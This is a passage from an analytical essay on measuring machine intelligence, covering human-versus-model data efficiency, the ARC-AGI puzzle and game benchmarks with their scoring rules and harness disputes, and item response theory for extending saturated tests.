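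Towell's real example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Biologists had worked on the problem for decades, with supercomputers, before AlphaFold solved it, and no one can follow how it reaches a particular answer. Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is a human tool because people built it. But if tools include machines that find patterns their users can't understand, the claim that people can match machines by using tools is much weaker.

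Smith makes a related argument that people who work together have to explain patterns to each other, so a group may be unable to learn a pattern too diffuse to explain. He cites language. Researchers tried for decades to write down its rules and failed, and AI models later learned to use it fluently. But children also learn language without being able to state its rules, so the example shows a limit on what people can put into words, which is narrower than a limit on what they can learn.

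*Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) gives some support to Towell. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that people differ from other animals mainly because evolution increased their overall capacity to process information, not because they acquired special new abilities. If so, capacity was central to human intelligence, and Chollet's separation of capacity from intelligence looks doubtful. It would not follow that a further increase in capacity would help as much.

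### How much data people and machines use

In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), host Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Patel calls this close to a millionfold difference. Even at 10 trillion tokens, it would be 50,000-fold.

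Driving shows a similar gap. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's previous 16 years of seeing and moving.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that most such comparisons are unfair because they compare an experienced person with an untrained network. A trained language model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface correctly after reading the documentation once. Chollet's formula has the same ambiguity, since the model's training text can count as either priors or experience, depending on when measurement begins.

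A 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, which the essay describes, shows how much people rely on what they already know. The researchers disguised the ladders, monsters and keys in a simple video game. When they hid the main visual cues all at once, players' average time rose from under 2 minutes to over 20, and players explored almost at random. A learning program playing a smaller version of the game was largely unaffected by losing most of these cues, because it had never used them.

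Evolution supplied some of that knowledge, but it can't have supplied a trained network. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes, while Patel puts leading models in the terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings and goals for learning. The genome could still hold more information than all the words of a childhood, which contain only 0.8 billion bits at the LessWrong essay's figure of about 4 bits per token. But at that rate a training set of 40 trillion tokens contains 160 trillion bits, about 27,000 times what the genome could hold, so inherited knowledge can't make up the difference in quantity.

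Sensory data could explain why children learn faster. The essay estimates that the eyes send a child's brain about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by the age of 12, some 15 times the information in the largest open text collections. But people who are born blind miss nearly all of this and are just as intelligent, as the AI researcher Steven Byrnes points out in a comment. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on Gwern's site, makes the same objection. It also questions whether children learn faster because they choose what to explore, since their choices don't look especially informative.

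Size is another possible explanation. The brain has roughly 150 trillion connections, perhaps 15 times as many as the largest models have parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and larger models need less data. Patel uses a standard formula for a model's prediction error to estimate how much less:

error = c + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. When developers divide a fixed amount of computing in the best way between size and data, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. An infinitely large model would have no A/N^α term. It could then reach the same error with (1 + β/α)^(1/β) times less data. With the published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, that is about 8.5 times less, a small part of a gap of 50,000 or more.

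A commenter on Dwarkesh Podcast objects that prediction error is the wrong measure, because people are much worse than language models at guessing the next word. No amount of reading would bring a person's error down to a leading model's. So although the formula shows that size alone won't make today's training methods data-efficient, it can't measure how much more efficiently people learn from data.

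Machines have come close to people, or passed them, when developers have designed them to learn from little experience. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program that learns how a game works and plans ahead, had about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games and beat the human reference score on 15. It did very badly on games where rewards are rare, scoring 100 on Private Eye against a human score of nearly 70,000. Such programs use far more computing on each example. Developers of language models have had little reason to do the same, because new text has usually cost less than the computing needed to learn more from old text.

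Patel's best reply is that the gap persists after training. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language, but AI companies still pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new skill. Byrnes adds that no existing general method could learn to drive in 30 hours, even after the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading. The LessWrong essay's author replied that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 had a 60% chance of driving as well as a person after about two years of varied driving. If that means two years of continuous driving, it is nearly 600 times the human learner's 30 hours.

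## Testing abstraction with puzzles

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula, so researchers compare systems with puzzles. Psychologists have tested people this way since the 1930s, but a high score is weaker evidence of reasoning ability in a machine than in a person.

### Matrix puzzles

The best-known set is Raven's Progressive Matrices, which John Raven published in 1938. A typical puzzle is a three-by-three square of pictures with the last one missing, and the solver picks the missing picture from eight choices. Here is an easy one:

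- ● , ●● , ●●●
- ■ , ■■ , ■■■
- ▲ , ▲▲ , ?

The number of shapes rises by one along each row and the kind of shape stays the same, so the answer is three triangles. The wrong choices might include two triangles, which breaks the number rule, and three squares, which breaks the shape rule.

People who do well on matrix puzzles also tend to do well on tests of vocabulary or arithmetic, probably because the tests draw on some of the same abilities. A machine's abilities need not be correlated in this way, since a developer can build a program that is good at matrix puzzles and useless for anything else.

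*Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018), by David Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind, tested how far networks' abstract reasoning extends by controlling which puzzles they trained on. Each computer-generated puzzle uses up to four combinations of a rule, an object type and an attribute, as *Slot Abstractors* (2024) explains. For example, "progression, shape, size" means the shapes grow along the row. Under another rule, the third picture contains whatever appears in exactly one of the first two.

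In one version of the experiment, the researchers left some of the 29 possible combinations out of the practice puzzles and put at least one of the omitted combinations into every test puzzle. In another, called extrapolation, the practice puzzles used only the lower half of the range of sizes and shades, and the test puzzles used the upper half.

The best network got 63% right when the test puzzles were of the same kind as the training puzzles. It got 19% on new combinations and 17% on extrapolation, where guessing would get 12.5%. After training on 1.2 million puzzles, it could hardly apply a rule about growing shapes to larger shapes, a change most people wouldn't notice. These networks are long out of date, but testers can still use the method on newer systems by changing something that shouldn't matter and checking whether the score falls.

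### Two ARC tasks

Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, makes narrow practice less useful by giving every task a different rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, each showing a grid before and after some change, and must produce the "after" grid for a new "before" grid. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and every cell must be correct. The solver gets two attempts, with no answer choices to pick from.

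In one ARC-AGI-1 task, each grid is four cells by four, with some cells blank. The solver has to fill the blanks so that each of four colours appears once in every row and column, like a tiny sudoku. The solver isn't told this rule and has to notice it in the finished grids.

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but harder rules. According to Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, its designers removed every puzzle that brute force could solve, and most of the new ones combine two or more rules. In one task, a key at the edge of the grid shows small shapes in different colours, each with a different number of holes. The solver has to give each larger shape elsewhere in the grid the colour of the key shape with the same number of holes. This requires recognising the key, working out that it refers to holes and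 not outlines, and then applying it.

### Hidden tasks and cost limits

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) notes that Chollet kept 200 of the original tasks hidden so developers couldn't write the answers into code. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that ARC-AGI-2 has two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. To test a commercial model, the organisers have to send the tasks to the company's computers, where they might leak. They use the "semi-private" set for this and keep the fully private set to decide their annual contest.

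Contest entries run without internet access on limited hardware. In 2026, each entry had four graphics processors for twelve hours to solve 240 tasks, an average of three minutes per task. This limit discourages brute-force search. People spent a median of 2.3 minutes per task.

The ARC-AGI benchmarks use human performance as the standard for difficulty. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and the designers kept only tasks that at least two people solved. This doesn't mean an average person would score 100%. On the somewhat easier public tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the human average was 64%.

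### From 24% to 91%

The first large jump came on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 passed the contest's grand prize target of 85%. It was ineligible for the prize because it was a commercial model running outside the contest's limits.

| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Best contest entry | ARC-AGI-1, private | 54% |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, low effort | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 76% |
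| December 2024 | o3 preview, high effort | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 88% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, best contest entry | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.03% |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, best contest entry | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25% |

ARC-AGI-2 lowered scores again, but only for about a year and a half. NVARC, which won the 2025 contest, cost 20 cents a task. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the contest, reported that the best commercial model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 a task.

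The 2026 winner is Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the system ran offline on hidden tasks. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85%. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues had judged that high accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 was mainly an engineering problem, but that achieving it efficiently needed new scientific ideas. By the end of the year, Chen's entry had achieved high accuracy efficiently, if efficiency means the computing used during the test. The contest doesn't count the computing used to train a model beforehand.

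The winning score is equivalent to solving about 110 of the 120 tasks, so the test is close to its ceiling. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a machine reasons better than people, because people have solved every task. ARC Prize has since moved to games whose rules the player must discover.

### Writing, testing and revising programs

Most of the successful systems use what Chollet and colleagues call a *refinement loop*. Each system proposes a program for the hidden rule, runs it on the example pairs, and uses the errors to write a better one.

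Suppose a model working on the puzzle with the reversed rows first proposes sorting each row from smallest to largest. This works for 4 1 but turns 2 9 5 into 2 5 9 instead of 5 9 2. After being told about the error, the model proposes swapping the first and last numbers. This fits all the examples, so the loop stops.

Reversing the row also fits the examples, but the contest allows two attempts, so a system can run both programs on 6 1 2 5, submit 5 1 2 6 and 5 2 1 6, and get full credit.

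Programs can take several forms. Jeremy Berman's system writes them in English, while Eric Pang's writes them in Python and saves useful pieces for later tasks. NVARC instead adjusts a neural network on each task's examples before answering, so the "program" is the adjusted network.

A loop can also improve a model that someone else built. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 at 81 cents a task. The company Poetiq added a loop in which the model writes code, runs it, fixes the errors and combines several independent attempts. This raised the score to 54%, at about 38 times the cost. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, one observer objected that the method is specific to ARC. Poetiq replied that the solver is specialised but the larger system behind it is meant for general use.

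*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a 2026 entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model write and test programs in separate workspaces, and a final stage inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The model has 176 billion parameters, so Frieder had to remove parts of it and store the remaining parameters less precisely to fit it on the contest's hardware. He attributes the score to many such choices rather than to any single idea.

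### Very small models and AlexNot

Much smaller systems can solve some of the puzzles. The scores below come from different sets of tasks, some public and some hidden, so small differences mean little.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| A 2026 model trained from scratch | 76 million | – | 35.69% |
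| NVARC | 4 billion | – | 24.03% |
| AlexNot | none | – | 13.33% |

CompressARC attempts each puzzle without training on any others first. It starts with random numbers in a neural network and adjusts them to produce the shortest description of the puzzle it can find, which includes an answer. This takes about 20 minutes on an ordinary gaming graphics card. The method applies the idea of program length, and its score of 20% without any training data is strong evidence that it works for some visual rules.

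The Tiny Recursive Model starts with a rough answer and improves it up to 16 times. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports almost the same score from a small network trained for an hour and a half on one graphics card. Vakde notes that although each puzzle has its own rule, every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles. A network can therefore learn the concepts from about a thousand puzzles and recombine them. This is a real form of generalisation, but such a network can only fill in grids.

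Case and Danger's AlexNot searches for the program that best compresses the examples, without using a neural network. It repeatedly alters its most promising programs and keeps the improvements. Hand-written detectors for features such as objects and symmetry guide the search. People can read every program AlexNot finds.

AlexNot's score of 13.33% is slightly above that of the third-placed entry in the 2025 contest, though it comes from public tasks, which developers can study. More remarkably, AlexNot needs only 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time per task, which costs $0.000035. NVARC costs more than 5,000 times as much. The two systems together scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, so AlexNot evidently solves some puzzles that NVARC misses. On Chollet's measure, though, the pattern detectors would count as prior knowledge.

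### Right answers from unintended rules

The ARC contests score only the finished grid, so they can't show which rule a system used. Psychologists distinguish *performance*, such as a test score, from *competence*, the ability the test is supposed to measure. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) compared the two by asking models to state the rule as well as give the answer.

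ConceptARC is a set of relatively simple puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with 30 test grids for each concept. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found GPT-4 far behind people on these puzzles. Two years later, o3 got 77% of the grids right and people got 73%. Results varied widely by concept. With a tool for running code, o3 scored 80% on counting puzzles, compared with 61% for people. On puzzles about cleaning up a picture, where the answer is a large grid that has to be copied exactly, it scored 47%, compared with 89% for people.

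In one puzzle the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the objects by size, broke ties by colour and removed the first two. The models received the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour, and Gemini used these digits to order the colours. Its rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 took the digits that appeared least often and chose the second smallest, which happened to be right.

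The researchers sorted the stated rules by hand. For both o3 and Gemini, about 27% of correct answers came with a rule that was either unintended or wrong, compared with about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. The human figure is less certain because 19% of people's rules for correct answers were too unclear to classify. Leaving those out raises the human figure to about 9%.

A model might not have used the rule it stated, but its grid matched that rule in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, however, each model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only a little over half of the cases.

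An unintended rule that fits the examples is arguably no worse than the intended one, since only the author's preference makes it unintended, as with swapping and reversing. But two rules that agree on every example often disagree on the next case. By the researchers' figures, o3 with the code tool stated the intended rule for about 275 of the 480 grids and got 264 of them right, or 96%. It stated an unintended rule that fitted all the examples for about 137 grids and got 76 right, or 55%. The intended rules were bound to do better because the author's rule determines the correct answer, but the gap would be much smaller if the unintended rules usually gave the same answer.

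The study also compares people who saw coloured pictures with models that saw digits. People might take the same shortcuts if they worked from digits, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that this wouldn't affect their main point, because others had taken high scores on the digit version as evidence that models reason with humanlike abstractions.

When the models worked from pictures, their scores understated how often they recognised the intended rule. With the code tool, o3 stated that rule for 40% of the grids but produced the right answer for only 29%. Gemini's figures were 24% and 6%. Both models often failed to apply a rule they had recognised, partly because they had trouble reading the grid's size from the picture.

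### Familiarity with the format

Hidden tasks stop a model from memorising the answers, but not from becoming familiar with this type of puzzle. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its reasoning included the phrase "Target is Green (3)". In ARC's usual colour scheme, 3 stands for green, but the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours, so Gemini must have learned the scheme in training.

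Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC puzzles were well represented in Gemini's training data. They think this helps models with the hidden tasks, because those resemble the public ones, but they can't tell how much it helps or whether the developers included the puzzles on purpose. The colour scheme is weak evidence of an unfair advantage, because it has been public since 2019 and the fact that 3 means green isn't enough to solve a puzzle.

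Chollet and colleagues also argue more broadly that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, depends on prior knowledge. This contrast seems too sharp, since the players in Dubey's video game experiment relied heavily on familiar cues. Chollet and colleagues do accept that reasoning models have some fluid intelligence and can adapt to tasks somewhat different from those they were trained on.

Beger and colleagues later ran a more direct test on GPT-5.2. They replaced each digit in the public ARC puzzles with a symbol, such as ? for 1 and @ for 3, and changed nothing else. Accuracy, averaged over two runs, fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

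Beger and colleagues think GPT-5.2 had adapted too closely to the digits through training on ARC puzzles. Alternatively, the symbols may have made the grids harder to read. Language models process text in chunks, and a row of punctuation marks may split into chunks less neatly than a row of digits. Keeping the digits but shuffling which colour each one stands for would help separate the two explanations. The 2026 winners' code is public, so anyone could run both tests on it.

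## Testing learning in unfamiliar games

The ARC grid puzzles give the solver all the evidence at once, but in most unfamiliar situations people have to find it themselves by trying things and watching what happens. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026, tests this ability with small video games that come without instructions. Players score higher when they need fewer moves.

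### What the player sees

On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and makes one move. The controls are some or all of five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing changes between moves, so fast reflexes don't help. The prompt for AI models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise covers only how to reply. Players have to work out what the keys do, which objects matter and what counts as winning.

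According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, the games contain no letters, numbers, familiar icons or conventions such as green for "go". They draw on basic ideas such as collisions, gravity, symmetry and the difference between inside and outside. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

The designers used a measure based on program length to check that each game was new. If one program could play two games and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar. They also wanted random play to solve a level at most once in 10,000 tries, but were more lenient about first levels. In one public game, random play wins the first level once in 355 tries.

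There are 135 games, of which 25 are public. The other 110 are hidden, and ARC Prize made them harder than the public ones and deliberately different. It tests commercial models on half of the hidden games and uses the other half for its contest.

### The human baseline

ARC Prize tested nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Each person had one attempt at a game and about 20 minutes to complete it. About ten people tried each game. As with ARC-AGI-2, the designers kept only the games that at least two people finished.

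ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, but a typical person wouldn't score 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which total 342 attempts. People finished the game in 145 of those attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. The hidden games are harder than the public ones.

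### Scoring a level

The score for each completed level is

S = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²,

where *a* is the number of moves the system made and *h* is the human baseline, the median number of moves among the testers who finished that level. Thinking, using tools and writing notes don't count as moves.

If the human baseline is 30 moves and a system takes 40, its score is (30/40)², or 56%. At 60 moves it gets 25%. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for wasted moves, which discourages trying everything until something works. ARC Prize also stops a run once it has used five times the human number of moves, so a system that needs more than 150 moves here gets nothing.

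Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. A system that matches the baseline on the first four levels and fails the fifth gets 10/15, or 67%. It can't make up for the missing level by playing the others more efficiently, because the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The overall score is the average over all games.

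ARC Prize revised the scoring in April 2026. The baseline had been the second-best tester, and no level could score more than 100%. If the second-best tester in the example took 24 moves, the system that took 40 would have scored only 36%. ARC Prize found that a very tight baseline rewarded luck, because in at least one level an early choice could rule out the shortest solution. The old cap also meant that one poor level pulled a player below 100% even if they had beaten the baseline easily on all the others. The revision changed scores by only about half a percentage point. (The formula in the paper lets a level score up to 1.15², or 132%, although the text gives the maximum as 115%.)

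### From below 1% to 100%

No leading model scored above 0.5% at launch. The table shows some later results on the hidden games. The last three models' standard scores come from Faisal, and the other scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* page. The two score columns are for different harnesses, the software that gives a model its observations and carries out its moves.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
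|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Many news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and that on the same harness the increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a very large jump for two months. The harness also changes the ranking, since Fable 5.2 leads on the standard one and GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the other.

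### What the model remembers between moves

A language model retains nothing between requests, so the software has to resend any earlier text the model needs. ARC Prize's Standard harness resends the model's visible replies, which can include notes the model wrote for later use, but not the private reasoning it produced before replying.

When OpenAI examined the harness in July, the harness also dropped the oldest part of the game's history once the record passed 175,000 characters. One grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the record could hold no more than 42 grids, and a long game needs many more moves than that.

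The Provider Adapter uses the memory features each company offers its customers. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the private reasoning and, when the history gets too long, replaces the older part with a summary, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) tested these two features with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. Without them, the model had to work out the game again after every move, because it could see its earlier moves but not its reasons for making them. OpenAI also estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48%. The usual comparison with a human score of 100% had therefore made the gap between models and ordinary people look larger than it was.

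The case for the Provider Adapter is that human testers keep their memories too. Someone who presses a key to test a theory still remembers the theory when the screen changes. Developers also train models to use their earlier reasoning, so removing it tests the models under conditions that customers rarely face. Chollet accepted this argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general settings fair if every customer can use them and ARC Prize reports them clearly, but he rules out harnesses that are built for the test or contain knowledge of its format.

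The argument for the Standard harness is that it gives every model the same interface. When each company uses its own settings, a difference in scores may come from the memory software rather than the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also argues that a future system with general intelligence should be able to manage with its own notes. The Next Web adds that OpenAI sells a model but the 99.9% score belongs to an assembled system, though any developer can switch on the same features.

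The detailed results suggest that the Standard harness partly measures how well a model takes notes. With this harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort but 35.2% with reasoning switched off, possibly because a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. The Provider Adapter raised the score with reasoning switched off to 96.7%. Those runs presumably had no private reasoning to preserve, so the summaries may have made most of the difference.

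The adapter gives Astra memory but no information about the games, so the result with the adapter is better evidence of how well Astra can work out unfamiliar rules. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing models under the same restrictions.

### Harnesses that supply a method

Some harnesses do more than preserve memory. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and tried them on the rest of the public set. One harness, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. A method that fits some games may be useless for others, so ARC Prize excludes specially built harnesses from its official scores.

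Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a more general method, called Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. A model using Schema treats each game as a physicist would treat an unfamiliar system. It decides which parts of the grid are objects, writes a program that predicts how they change after each move, and checks the program against everything that has happened so far. It then uses the program to plan, testing moves there without making them in the game.

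On the public games, Schema raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 95.35%, compared with 13.3% on the Standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 reached about 99%. For Schema's results, the researchers used a stronger model or setting to rerun every game that scored below 80% and kept the better score, whereas human testers had only one attempt. But second attempts are unlikely to explain most of the rise from 38% to 95%. The model could evidently find most of the rules when given a good procedure for looking.

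GPT-6 Astra needed less help with the procedure. ARC Prize found that it wrote notes in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for moving two coloured mechanisms. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze, added rules for combat and moving guards, and built another program to check its predictions against the screen. Schema's developers had supplied a similar method by hand. Frieder's offline contest entry, which similarly keeps confirmed rules and rejected ideas in files, scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard.

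### Fewer moves than people

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer moves per level. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines could finish the games. It now thinks that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people.

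The optimum can't be worse than what Astra achieved, so the median tester used about twice as many moves as necessary, or more. This contradicts the claim that ordinary people are already close to the optimum, at least on this measure.

The evidence against Chollet's version of the claim is weaker, because he was talking about smart people and the baseline is a median of the general public. The median leaves out people who failed the level, so it is probably a little better than the typical tester's result. The best testers used fewer moves than the median, and ARC Prize's comparison doesn't show how often Astra beat them.

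The testers also had little reason to save moves. ARC Prize paid them a bonus for finishing games, and pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than thinking about it. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Nobody told the models about the scoring either, but they spent far more effort on each move. Astra's run cost about $315 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they tried, plus the bonus. The same people might need many fewer moves if each move cost them a dollar. The test measures how much a player learns from each move and ignores how much the player thinks between moves.

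### The best possible play without the rules

A small invented game shows what an ideal player could achieve. A token stands on a row of squares, with a red square two steps to its left and a blue square three steps to its right. Reaching one of the coloured squares wins the game, and reaching the other does nothing. Two unlabelled buttons move the token, one to the left and one to the right. The player doesn't know which button is which or which colour wins, and all four combinations are equally likely.

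Someone who knows the rules needs two moves if red wins and three if blue wins, an average of 2.5. Someone who doesn't know the rules has to press a button to find out what it does, then choose which square to try first. If that square is wrong, reaching the other takes five more moves.

| First press moves the token | Average moves if red is next | Average moves if blue is next |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 4.5 | 7.5 |
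| Right | 6.5 | 5.5 |

The best plan is to keep going in whichever direction the token first moves. This takes 4.5 moves on average after a first step to the left and 5.5 after a first step to the right, so the overall average is 5. No reasoner can do better, however intelligent. A player who always tries red first averages 5.5, so better reasoning saves half a move. The other 2.5 moves come from not knowing the rules and can't be avoided.

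That loss depends on the player's prior. If the left-hand button reliably moved the token left, as in most games, a player who assumed so could head straight for red and average 4.5. The best possible score is therefore defined only for a given set of games and a probability for each. Universal intelligence has the same difficulty with the choice of reference machine.

Luck also affects scores. If red wins, players who follow the best plan finish in either two moves or eight, depending on which button they press first. Among ten such players, the second-best will almost certainly finish in two. Under ARC Prize's original scoring, an equally good player who started with the other button would have scored (2/8)², or about 6%.

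ARC Prize's paper estimates an "optimal playthrough" for its games, but this assumes a player who already understands the rules, like the 2.5 in the invented game. It also records the fewest moves any tester needed on each level at the first attempt, but some of these records include lucky guesses. The real limit for a newcomer corresponds to the 5 in the invented game. Calculating it for an ARC-AGI-3 game would require a list of all the rules the game might have had and the probability of each.

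The test's ceiling comes much sooner. The formula caps the ratio at 1.15, so a system gets the maximum score for a level once it uses about 13% fewer moves than the median tester. GPT-6.2 Astra used 51.7% fewer on average, so it was probably well past that point on many levels. If the median tester took eight moves in the invented game, a system that took six would get the same score as one that took two. Astra's 100% means it has reached the top of the scale, and a later model could halve the number of moves again without changing the score.

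### What fixed rules leave out

ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and have definite goals, unlike much of the real world. In a deterministic game, a player needs to run an experiment only once. In the invented game, one press of either button shows what both do. If each button instead moved the token the wrong way one time in five, a player who pressed once would have a 20% chance of getting the controls backwards. A second press of the same button with the same result would reduce that to about 6%. The player would have to decide how many times to test the buttons before relying on the results, a decision that the ARC-AGI-3 games mostly don't require.

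A first attempt also can't show how much a player gains from practice. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports a test in which models play a board game ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially. Earlier models improved little, so a model can be good at working out a new game and still gain little from repeating it.

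ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas and not only the use of known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation. Such tasks will be harder to score. A game has an end, so scorers can count the moves it takes to win, but an invention can usually be improved, and there may be no way to tell how much better the best possible one would be.

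## Scales that continue after a test is solved

FrontierMath is a set of 300 mathematics questions, ranging from upper-undergraduate level to problems that Fields Medal winners find hard. The best AI score rose from 2% at the start of 2025 to 40.7% at the end, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that models reached 94% by September 2026.

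FrontierMath is now saturated. With top scores at 94%, it can hardly separate the best systems, and even a much better model could gain only six more points. Harder questions would separate the models again, but nobody could compare 40% on a new test with 94% on the old one. Schools have the same problem when pupils sit different exams, and they solve it with item response theory, which places people and questions on one scale of latent ability. Testers can't observe this ability directly, so they infer it from results on questions of different difficulty.

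### Estimating ability from five questions

In the simplest version, a system with ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − *b*))).

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. If ability is one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is three points higher, 95%. The chance depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the scale's zero is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius.

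Suppose five questions have difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a system solves the easiest three. The best estimate of its ability, θ, is the value that makes these results most likely. With this formula, that is the value at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. At θ = 0, the probabilities of solving the five questions add up to 2.5. At θ = 0.59, they are 0.93, 0.83, 0.64, 0.40 and 0.20, which add up to 3, so the estimate is 0.59.

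The standard error of a system's estimated ability is roughly 1/√(Σ P(1 − P)), where P is the system's probability of solving each question. A question that the system is almost certain to solve adds very little to this sum, so easy questions hardly help to measure a strong system's ability.

| Results | Estimated ability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the easiest 3 of 5 | 0.59 | 1.1 |
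| Solves the easiest 4 of 5 | 1.93 | 1.3 |
| Solves all 5 | infinite | none |
| Solves all 5, fails a sixth of difficulty 5 | 3.80 | 1.6 |

A system that solves all five questions has no finite ability estimate. Its probabilities of solving each question would have to add up to 5, but each is always below 1. The chance of a perfect score is 30% at θ = 2, 82% at θ = 4 and 97% at θ = 6, so a higher ability always fits the results better. The five questions contain no evidence about where the system's ability ends, so a perfect score doesn't show that its ability is infinite.

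One failure on a harder question brings the estimate back to 3.80. A statistician could also get a finite number by assuming in advance that extreme abilities are unlikely, but that assumption would largely determine the number. Extending the scale with evidence requires harder questions.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

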